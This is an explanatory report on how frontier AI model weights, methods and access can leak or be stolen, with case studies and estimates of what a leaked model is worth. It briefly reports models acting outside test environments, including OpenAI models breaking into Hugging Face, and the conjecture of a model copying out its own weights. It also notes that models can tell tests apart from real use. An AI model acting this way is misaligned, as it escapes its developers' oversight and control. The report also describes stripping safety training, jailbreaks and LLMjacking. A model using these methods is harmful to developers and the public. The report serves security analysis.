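# What happens if a powerful AI model leaks or is released by accident

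## What can get out, by which routes, and who ends up with it

An AI model leak is the unauthorised loss, including by theft, of a model or of the things people need to build and use one: the file that holds what the model has learned, the code around it, the methods behind it, or access to the running system. In an accidental release, the developer itself publishes the model by mistake or before finishing its own checks. Leaks and accidental releases matter most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A small number of companies, including the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic, build these models at great expense. Much of the worry concerns a later stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without an agreed definition that here means a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. No leak of an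 AGI is on record, so claims about one rest on leaks of weaker models, on formal models and exercises, and on a good deal of conjecture.

### The file, and why nobody can call it back

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data. The finished file contains nearly everything the training produced. RAND (2024), an American research institute with long ties to national security work, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the file avoids that expense. To run the model, they need computing power and the architecture, the structure the developer fixed before training, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

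Most frontier developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. This lets them monitor requests, block some of them, close an account or switch the model off. These controls run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a copy of the weights held elsewhere. The copy keeps the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, but whoever holds the weights can train it away. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said his group had stripped the safety training out of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars.

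Copying also leaves the original in place. The new holder can make further copies, and no court or agency can confirm that all of them are gone. RAND described the one clear case it knew of (and a second, arguable one) as irreversible, and saw no value in guarding particular copies of a model once the public has it. Open-weight models are already in this position, because their developers deliberately publish them for anyone to download.

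### Losses other than the weights

A developer can lose much less than a model's weights, or something worth more in the long run. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which argues for stronger security, lists three of the smaller losses, all at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March, an error in the company's web publishing system revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, earlier than Anthropic intended. Rivals and governments learned that the model existed, but outsiders gained no new tool. Later that month, Anthropic mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming application, which is built around a model but does not contain it. In April, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview itself. A developer can end this kind of access, unlike the other two losses, but the intruders keep any answers they have already collected.

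The value of a stolen research method depends on who gets it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, whether in training, in refinement afterwards, or in running the finished model. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief a working product the same day, a stolen method has to be applied by someone with the chips, data and engineers to do so. That person could then build better models, possibly over several generations. A thief without those resources could still sell the method to someone who has them.

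Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. On that average, a competitor a year behind on methods alone would need about three times the computing power for the same result. Insights vary widely in how long they stay valuable, from years to the few weeks it takes a rival to find the same trick.

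Methods are also harder to contain than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, and a company can confine them to a few servers. But an important idea may fit into a few sentences, and many employees need to know it to do their jobs. Leaked weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

### The routes

A state can steal a model. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what most needs doing. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first for importance. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. They disclosed that several recommendations could enlarge its market, but did not name deterrence among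 them.

An insider can steal a model or help someone else steal it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an employee who hands weights to a foreign government, and adds that researchers often work with versions that lack the public product's safeguards. A model taken by an insider may therefore be more dangerous than any version customers have used. Who ends up with it depends on the insider's motive. An employee might give it to a state, sell it to criminals, or publish it out of conviction.

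Selected early users are a newer route for leaks. According to Conger's *Autonomous Threat*, Anthropic offered its Mythos model to a small group of organisations in April 2026 so they could prepare their defences. OpenAI and Google later did much the same with their cybersecurity models. An early user who betrays the developer's trust can normally pass on only access and outputs, because the weights stay with the developer. But if the developer lets a customer run the model on the customer's own machines, the customer has to protect the weights too.

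A developer can publish a model by mistake, without any adversary being involved. If the file is at a public address, anyone with internet access could download it immediately. A developer may also release a model before testing is complete, and so may not know what the model can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A developer that finds the problem after release can still withdraw the model if it is hosted, but not if the weights have been published.

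Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its files. One developer sends a large number of questions to another's model and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based AI firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main American model families. The loss is partial and gradual, so the leak has no single date. The developer of the copied model can close the accounts involved but cannot recover the answers.

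The last route is that a model with access to its developer's internal systems might copy its own weights to an outside machine, without a human thief. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this possibility as a form of insider threat. This remains conjecture. Models have acted outside their test environments, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report one such case in *AISN #78*, in which OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But a model can do that without copying its weights anywhere.

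### Four questions to ask of any leak

The route alone is a poor guide to the consequences. The rest of this report relies on four better questions: what got out, who holds it, who knows it got out, and what the developer can still withdraw. The "holder" is whoever can run the model, which may be one state, one criminal group or everyone with enough computing power.

If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a capable, unreleased model, it is the only outside holder and has every reason to keep quiet. The developer may not find out for years, or may never find out. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. The developer's own government may go on believing that its country is ahead. The people who maintain hospital networks or banking software get no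 warning that a new tool is being used against them, and no chance to try it themselves.

In the second case, somebody posts a download link. Criminals can download the model, but so can rival companies, academics and network defenders, and all of them know within hours that it is available. Governments therefore have to assume that every adversary has a copy.

Whether a model file is stolen secretly or leaked publicly, the file is the same and its developer cannot withdraw it. A secret theft gives one party a hidden advantage, while a public leak sets off a scramble. A secret theft can also become a public leak, because the thief may sell the file, publish it or fail to guard it, but a public leak cannot become secret again.

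### RAND's five security levels

The likelihood of theft depends on who is trying and how well the developer has prepared. The usual scale, published by RAND in 2024, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, including government security staff and senior people at frontier AI companies. The figures below for attackers' resources are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

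| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with few resources but real access |
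| SL4 | Leading state cyber organisations in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states pursuing a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

The steps between levels are uneven. The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5, and RAND is less confident in the defense. It says a system at SL4 can "likely thwart" most of the operations in its row, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely about the two lowest levels but hardly at all about the top two, so the upper half of the scale is best read as informed opinion. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker,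 while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later built a parallel scale for research methods, ISL1 to ISL5 (insight security levels), against the same five classes of attacker. It is based on compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The two lowest levels are good ordinary practice. ISL5 would require isolated facilities, travel restrictions, no remote work on the protected methods and possibly living quarters on site, which would be hard for researchers who are used to talking freely with colleagues. A company may reasonably choose different levels for weights and methods, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods, but its methods would then be fairly exposed even though the model was well guarded.

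### Where developers stand

Public estimates put the leading developers near the middle of the scale for weight security and have changed little since 2024. The Palisade Research director, who had previously worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In spring 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at SL3, with some of Anthropic's measures at or near SL4. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times cited security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3.

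The first of these is one informed person's guess, the second is an outside analyst's reading of public documents and news, and the third comes second-hand from unnamed sources. None is a published audit, but none of the three places these companies at a security level that would reliably stop a capable state. The companies' stated goals are higher. An earlier Anthropic policy described a future standard that would protect weights against state-level adversaries, and a critic replied in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that without more of a plan this amounted to "trust us".

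Cost explains part of the gap. The speaker in the 2024 talk estimated that SL5 would cost perhaps a third of an AI company's budget, but said the figure was not well calibrated. The speaker also argued that a company that paid this alone would fall behind its competitors. Gekker and colleagues likewise hold that the threat from states is more than any single company can address.

If the estimates are about right, a developer at SL3 has a fair defence against criminal groups and its own disgruntled staff, the thieves most likely to sell a model or post it online, but a weak defence against the thief with the most reason to keep the theft secret. The theft that current security is least able to prevent is therefore also the one that the public, and perhaps the developer, would take longest to hear about.

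## What has happened after leaks and mistaken releases so far

The publicly known leaks are a biased sample. Each came to light because somebody posted the files, outsiders found them, or a company had to warn its customers. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept quiet, that theft would not be included. Seven cases from 2023 to 2026 are documented in enough detail to trace from the loss to the reaction.

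### Three sets of weights that reached the public

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced a family of language models called LLaMA in February 2023. The models came in four sizes, ranging from 7 billion to 65 billion weights according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta offered copies only to researchers, officials and members of civil society whose applications it had approved. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking applications, a download link appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

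The link led to a torrent. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to switch off. The files spread quickly. CyberScoop found that someone had asked Meta, on the company's public code page, to add the torrent link there. Meta's control was loose in other ways too. A developer known as shawwn told The Verge he had downloaded his copy from Facebook, not from 4chan.

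Meta sent copyright notices to sites that offered copies of LLaMA or tools for downloading it. The notices got some pages taken down but could not stop the torrent. Meta's spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would not give up its open research practices. About a week after the torrent appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to ask how it had weighed the risks.

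In July, Meta let the public download the weights of the next version, Llama 2, as VentureBeat noted. The leak probably didn't force this decision. Its main effect was to make LLaMA's weights public sooner. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, says Meta had intended to open LLaMA anyway. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he also says Meta was giving the model to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely".

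Mistral, a French developer, publishes its smaller models and sells access to its larger ones. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Miqu was close to Mistral Medium, one of the paid models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer, and said the file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had distributed quite openly. A watermark may help a company trace a copy, but it doesn't stop anyone from running it. Mensch jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand that they remove the file.

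In September 2026, after code appeared for sale, Mistral denied that it had been hacked again. According to Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, the code looked a lot like material from a leak in May. Leaked files can turn up for sale months later, and the company then has to work out, in public, whether they came from a new theft or an old one.

A Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face in April 2024 and took it down about a day later. The team apologised and said it had missed a required test for toxic output. By then users had saved the files and uploaded them again, and hosting companies later began offering the model to customers. Microsoft had little ground to object because it had published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them. A publisher can't withdraw that permission just because it changes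 its mind.

### Three losses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026

Anthropic lost no weights in March and April 2026, yet the incidents drew more attention than Miqu or WizardLM-2 had.

The first leak exposed only information about a model. Anthropic had misconfigured its web publishing system and left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, then unreleased, where outsiders could find it. The draft described Mythos as the most capable model the company had built and warned of what it could do in cyberattacks. After journalists got in touch, Anthropic closed off the files and confirmed that it was testing a new model, but it could not take back the information. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell the next day merely on the prospect of such a model.

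At the end of March Anthropic published an update of Claude Code that mistakenly included a file from which outsiders could reconstruct the application's source code, about half a million lines. Copies appeared within hours on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Anthropic attributed the mistake to human error in packaging and asked GitHub to remove the copies. The request covered thousands of code collections, some of them legitimate, and Anthropic soon withdrew most of it. Meanwhile, programmers had begun to rewrite the application in other programming languages, and copyright law protects a company much less against rewrites than against copies. Rivals could now study how a successful product worked, including features that Anthropic had not announced.

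In the third loss, in April, Anthropic lost control of access to Mythos itself, which it was previewing to selected organisations under the name Project Glasswing. A small group that Anthropic had not selected got in through a contractor's environment. The members told Bloomberg that they wanted to try out a new model, not to do damage, but outsiders can't check this. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence that the intrusion had spread to its own systems. AI Engineering Weekly Digest (2026), a newsletter that picked up the story from TechCrunch, described it as the kind of failure that makes promises to restrict access carefully hard to defend.

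It was also hard to tell how serious the unauthorised access was, because accounts of the model's abilities differed so widely. According to the same newsletter, sources in the same week put the number of bugs Mythos had found for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, at either 271 or 3.

Anthropic remained vulnerable through its suppliers. In October 2026 the newsletter thezvi reported that security testers had used flaws in third-party products to reach the company's Slack, the chat system it uses for much of its work. Slack is unlikely to contain model weights, but it may well contain research methods.

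### The break-in at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies and claims more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It began notifying customers the next day, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). At that point Fireworks said it had found no evidence that the intruders had reached customers' models, datasets or personal information.

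In a second intrusion, criminals attacked a cloud company hosting Fireworks' research machines on 23 October and used that access a day later to enter the machines and run their own work, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

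On 9 November Fireworks revised its description of the first breach, saying that it had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*). Secrets are the passwords and keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another.

News outlets describe the last item differently. 林 writes of incomplete model weights, while the Russian business site Инк lists model weights with no qualifier. Fireworks' own phrase is the most reliable, but it is also ambiguous. An incomplete model could be one still in training, which may already work fairly well, or only the part of a finished model that the intruders obtained, which may be useless. Some of the models may also have been adapted versions of open-weight models that anyone can download, since serving such models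 is a large part of Fireworks' business.

The thieves may not have cared about the weights. Fireworks blamed a financially motivated criminal group and linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models on a victim's account and resell the access. A working key is worth more to them than a model file. Google's investigators, cited by Greig, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations.

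Most of the visible damage came from stolen access keys. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to some shared storage. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that an attacker used this key to reach records of users' coding sessions, some of which contained passwords. The attacker used those passwords to enter other Cursor systems and, on 29 October, planted a doctored version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The extension stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. It tried to install a backdoor on their computers.

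Uber, which also had data at Fireworks, notified nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken their personal data, Инк reports. Notion, a maker of office software, cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted what it had stored there, and Cursor moved its model traffic elsewhere. Investors seem to have been less troubled. The day after the November notice, Claims Journal reported that Fireworks, valued at $17.5 billion in July, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. The talks may not lead to a deal, and they may have started before investors knew the extent of the breach.

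### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, in 2024. This appears to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found no confirmed, publicly documented instance of weight theft as of December 2025.

Both statements can be true, because RAND counted leaks and the later report counted thefts. RAND's footnote refers to news stories about LLaMA and Miqu, a Mistral model. Mistral had willingly given Miqu to its customers, and Nevo understands that somebody who had LLaMA's weights published them. Passing the models on broke the developers' terms, but neither case is known to have involved a break-in. Nevo says his study was not about this kind of event.

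The December 2025 finding also counts only thefts that are "confirmed" and "publicly documented", which excludes any theft that the victim never noticed, or noticed and kept to itself. It is a fair summary of what the public knew, but it gives little reason to believe that no state has a stolen copy of a model.

The route into Fireworks was not new either. In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), researchers from the security firm Wiz describe breaking into three platforms that store or run models for many customers: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They reached other customers' private models, datasets and code, then told the companies, which fixed the flaws. This was a demonstration rather than a theft, but it showed that flaws in a platform can expose its customers' models.

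There is still no public confirmation that anyone has stolen the complete weights of a frontier model. The closest case is Fireworks, where the company confirmed that criminals broke in and that the break-in affected customers' models, which were partial or unfinished. Its statement does not establish that anyone took working weights, and the customers who have come forward (Uber, Notion and Cursor) described stolen data and keys. Distillation campaigns are not thefts of weights, since they take no files. The Financial Times report on security at OpenAI and Anthropic described exposure rather than a theft, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not independently verify the report.

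### The cases side by side

| Case | What got out | How | Who could use it | What the developer tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Complete weights | Link posted on 4chan | Anyone with a suitable computer | Copyright notices | Copies stayed in circulation |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Upload by a customer's employee | Anyone with a suitable computer | Asked for credit | Copies stayed in circulation |
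| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Complete weights | Published before a required test | Anyone with a suitable computer | Deleted the original | Users uploaded it again |
| Mythos draft, March 2026 | News of a model | Misconfigured publishing system | Nobody could run the model | Closed off the files | The news was already out |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code of an application | Extra file in an update | Anyone, but without the model | Takedown request, then narrowed | Copies and rewrites survived |
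| Mythos access, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | A contractor's environment | One small group | Opened an investigation | No weights lost; access revocable |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Keys, data, "incomplete models" | Misused credentials, then a cloud supplier | A criminal group | Revoked credentials, warned customers | Closed the known routes; what the thieves copied is still theirs |

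### What a developer can take back

No developer in these cases recovered files that had reached the public. This is limited evidence that recovery is impossible, because few of them tried hard. Meta was going to open its model anyway, Mistral joked about its leak, and Microsoft had already given everyone permission to copy its model. The cases show that deleting the original doesn't remove the copies, but they don't test what a government could achieve by outlawing the copies and pressing every hosting company to search for them. Such a campaign might keep a model off the large platforms, where casual users would look for it, but it wouldn't reach torrents or copies on private disks.

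Anthropic made the most energetic attempt to pull back leaked material, in the case of Claude Code. It had to act within hours to have any chance of success, and in its haste it also affected thousands of uninvolved parties. A developer trying to pull back a dangerous model would be under even more pressure and would probably make the same kind of mistake.

Withdrawing access works better, because the developer still controls it. It is slow when the intruder has stolen keys, since the victim has to find out which keys were taken and what each one gives access to. Fireworks noticed the first intrusion on 6 October. More than three weeks later, the attacker who had started with Cursor's key was still getting deeper into Cursor's systems. Cursor last saw malicious activity on 1 November.

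Public leaks and break-ins also differ in how soon the victim understands what it has lost. Meta and Mistral could follow the public link to see what had leaked. Fireworks first said it had "no evidence" of access to customers' models, and it took 34 days, with help from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, to admit that models were affected. A frontier developer in the same position might unintentionally give its government and customers a first account that was wrong about whether its models had been accessed.

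Investors' reactions to leaks have had little to do with how much was lost. A leaked draft web page about Mythos moved cybersecurity share prices because investors were guessing at what Mythos would do to the industry. A confirmed breach at Fireworks exposed the driving licences of thousands of people but apparently did not end its funding talks, as investors were looking at the company's growth. The first market response to a leak is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

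Nobody has yet seen what happens when a hostile group holds the complete weights of a dangerous model, so the calm that followed LLaMA, sometimes offered as a reason not to worry about the next leak, is weak evidence. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then open to the public, but it dates from early 2023 and is far weaker than the models that developers now restrict because of what they can do in a cyberattack. The group that reached Mythos had access to a dangerous model, but it never held the weights and, by its own account, meant no harm. The criminals in the Fireworks case were hostile, but what they are known to have reached was incomplete.

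## What a leaked model is worth to its new holder

The value of a leaked model depends heavily on what its new holder already has. A criminal group with the complete weights of a frontier model would have a very large file that it could not use at first. To get answers from the model, the group would need a cluster of expensive chips, software that fits that particular model, and people who can keep the cluster running.

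### Chips and software

Developers rarely publish the size of their closed frontier models, so the best guide is a large open-weight model. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published all 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. They take up 1,561 gigabytes, according to Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, and would take about three and a half hours to download on a gigabit connection. Kimi K3 uses only a small fraction of its weights to process each word fragment, but the holder still has to keep all of them in the chips' memory.

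vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from an open-source project whose software runs language models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. The model barely fits on the eight B300s, and on Nvidia's B200 chips it needs at least 16. Older chips work too. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s for $64 an hour in total, and had it answering requests eleven minutes after starting the software. Hyperstack sells this service and has a reason to make it look easy, but NVIDIA publishes a recipe for 32 H200s, and *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes getting by with 16. Hardware needs are also rising. Moonshot's previous models had about 1 trillion weights, according to Spheron, another cloud company.

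At Hyperstack's price, one installation costs about $1,500 a day, or $560,000 a year, which a small company could afford. A thousand installations would cost $560 million a year and need 32,000 chips, which providers might refuse to rent to a customer with a stolen model.

Kimi K3 also had software support that a stolen model would lack. vLLM's developers began adapting their software before Moonshot published the weights, and had to redesign part of its memory management to suit the model's unusual structure. The user with 16 H200s still ran into a memory fault in vLLM and switched to a competing program. A thief who copied only the weights of a closed model would have to write equivalent software alone or steal the developer's. A skilled team could probably write it, but no public case shows how long that would take.

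### Individuals, criminals, companies and states

Even after a public leak, some holders can do more with the model than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which presents a formal model of open-weight releases, notes that differences in computing power, expertise and organisation can preserve inequality even when the file is free.

An individual could rent 32 H100s for an evening for about $250, if they had the skill to set them up and the rental company didn't ask questions. Waiting may be easier, because hosting companies might start to offer the leaked model, as they did with WizardLM-2. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card also match the performance of frontier models within a year or less, according to an August 2025 analysis listed in *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

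Criminals already hijack other people's AI models, a practice called LLMjacking, to avoid paying for computing power. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that the security firm Symantec caught in the summer of 2026 with a decoy server posing as an unprotected AI model. The tool looks for models left open to the internet and directs them to plan and carry out break-ins, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The attackers also don't risk having their own accounts banned.

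This method gives criminals only whatever model the victim runs. To use a stolen frontier model, they would have to rent a cluster of top-end chips or take one over and stay unnoticed. A takeover is possible, since the intruders at Fireworks AI ran their own work on its research machines. With the weights, criminals would have a model that doesn't refuse, so they wouldn't need a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a commercial model past its safeguards. The operators of the tool that Symantec caught had to wrap their requests in one.

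A rival company has the engineers and often the chips, but it would struggle to sell a stolen model openly. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers the best performance for its price. Even then, Banerjee expects the victim to release its own best model and beat the thief on cost, because the victim operates on a larger scale. But an opinion piece in Palladium about open-weight models argues that research and training can take up more than half of a major developer's computing costs, which gives a firm that skips them an advantage on price. The thief's best chance is probably in a country where the victim doesn't sell and can't sue.

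The rival could also distil the stolen model and sell the result under its own name. Distillation through a customer account is getting harder. Anthropic said early evidence showed its new safeguards cutting the data harvested by about 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Those safeguards would not protect a copied file. But the holder of a stolen file has to run the model on its own chips. Distillation through an account runs on American infrastructure and spares the Chinese developer's limited chips, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out.

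A state that obtains a leaked model can bring together chips, engineers and secrecy to use it. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues that the most valuable targets are unreleased models, including those that developers build to speed up their own research. China could put these models to military use, search for unknown software flaws with them, or give them to its AI developers. American export controls might still leave it short of chips, but The Cipher Brief suggests that Chinese companies could get around this by distilling the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones.

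### Using the model, and learning from it

Speeding up AI research is the use that depends most on computing power. The holder needs chips to run many copies of the model as researchers and more chips to test the copies' ideas, since testing a training method usually means training a model with it. The holder also needs data and people who know how to build a successor. Few holders other than large AI companies and states have all of this.

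The holder may need only one installation of the model for a particular task, such as searching a program for flaws. Extra chips let the holder work on more targets at once, but it may want only one well-chosen target.

Studying the weights to learn how the developer made the model takes less computing power still, but it takes skilled researchers, and Banerjee expects them to find little beyond the architecture unless the model keeps learning while in use or the developer trained it on internal documents. Such a model may have absorbed trade secrets, which the holder could extract by asking it questions. A thief who mainly wants methods might do better to approach the people who know them. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

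### How long the file stays ahead

A copied model doesn't improve on its own, while other developers keep releasing better ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch measured how long it had been since the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, then averaged the results.

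This test is lenient. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

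In June 2026, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found a similar result on a different index. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

On these figures, a free model would match a stolen copy of the best closed model on the market within about four to seven months. A stolen unreleased model would stay ahead for longer, depending on how long the developer would have held it back. Open-weight models may catch up this quickly partly because of distillation. IBTimes UK reports unverified allegations that Moonshot and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that is true, better protection against distillation would slow them down, and a stolen model would keep its value longer.

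### Why the barriers weaken

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, examines how long governments can keep a dangerous AI capability away from people they don't trust. In its formal model, the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall after a developer first demonstrates it, because chips improve, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. An actor has a reason to acquire the capability once that cost drops below what the capability is worth to them.

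As the cost of access keeps falling, more actors can afford it. Governments will tolerate access for only some of them, so they have to stop a growing number of others, which makes enforcement more expensive. Eventually governments may be unable to sustain that enforcement, so controls can weaken even if nobody relaxes them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability initially costs $100 million to reproduce and that the cost halves every eight months, in line with the past pace of improvement in methods. The cost would fall to $12.5 million after two years and about $1.6 million after four. A criminal group that expects to make $5 million from the capability would have no financial reason to reproduce it until nearly three years had passed.

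Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing raise the cost of a capability, which mainly affects actors for whom it is only just worth having. A state that values it at billions will pay the higher price, and someone with little use for it would not have paid even the lower one. Sytsma concludes that such controls delay the spread of a capability for a limited time, which governments can extend by choosing forms of enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. They should use that time to build defences and to control the other things needed to turn a capability into harm. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory materials, which may remain scarce after the models have become common.

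A leak would abruptly speed up this process. A secret theft gives the file to one actor, who paid for the operation, while a public leak makes it available to others at almost no cost. They would still need chips, software and skilled people to use it. Controls on chips would then matter more, at least against holders who want to run the model on a large scale. Sytsma calls the framework "stylized", and it predicts the direction of change but not when controls will fail.

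### How quickly a leader recovers

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer is four months ahead of a rival, and the rival steals its best model. The theft erases the whole lead. If the rival then progresses at 60% of the developer's speed, the developer pulls ahead by 0.4 months' worth of progress every month, and after ten months it is four months ahead again.

If the leader was L months ahead before the leak and the new holder works at a fraction s of the leader's speed, the leader needs L / (1 − s) months to regain its lead.

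| Holder's speed, compared with the leader's | Time until the four-month lead is back |
|---|---|
| 0% (it cannot improve the model at all) | 4 months |
| 30% | 5.7 months |
| 60% | 10 months |
| 80% | 20 months |
| 90% | 40 months |
| 100% | Never |

At more than 100% of the leader's speed, the holder overtakes the leader. An increase from 80% to 90% adds 20 months to the recovery, so a forecast of how long a theft would matter depends heavily on a guess about the holder's speed.

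The rival still benefits from the theft after the leader recovers its four-month lead. Without the theft, the same slow rival would have been eight months behind by month ten, so it is four months better off. It keeps this gain only if it can build on the stolen model. If it can run the model but learns nothing from it, its own research starts four months behind the stolen model and takes 6.7 months to match it, after which its own models are better.

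A second theft erases the lead rebuilt since the first. If the rival steals the leader's newest model after five months, when the gap is two months, the leader doesn't regain its old lead until month 15. If the rival steals the newest model every five months, the leader never gets more than two months ahead, even though it works much faster.

The result also changes if the stolen model speeds up research, say by 50%. If the leader was already using the model before the theft, only the holder speeds up, from 60% of the leader's pace to 90%, and recovery takes 40 months instead of ten. If the model is so new that both sides start using it on the day of the theft, the leader rises to 150% of its old pace and the holder to 90%. The gap then grows each month by 0.6 months of research at the leader's old pace, and the leader regains its lead in under seven months. A holder short of chips would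 benefit less. If its pace rose only from 60% to 70% in this second case, the leader would recover in five months.

These calculations assume that both sides progress at a steady pace. If each new model sped up research further, the gap would no longer grow linearly, and even a few months with a stolen model could have a much larger effect on who led later.

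## Attackers, defenders and the time between them

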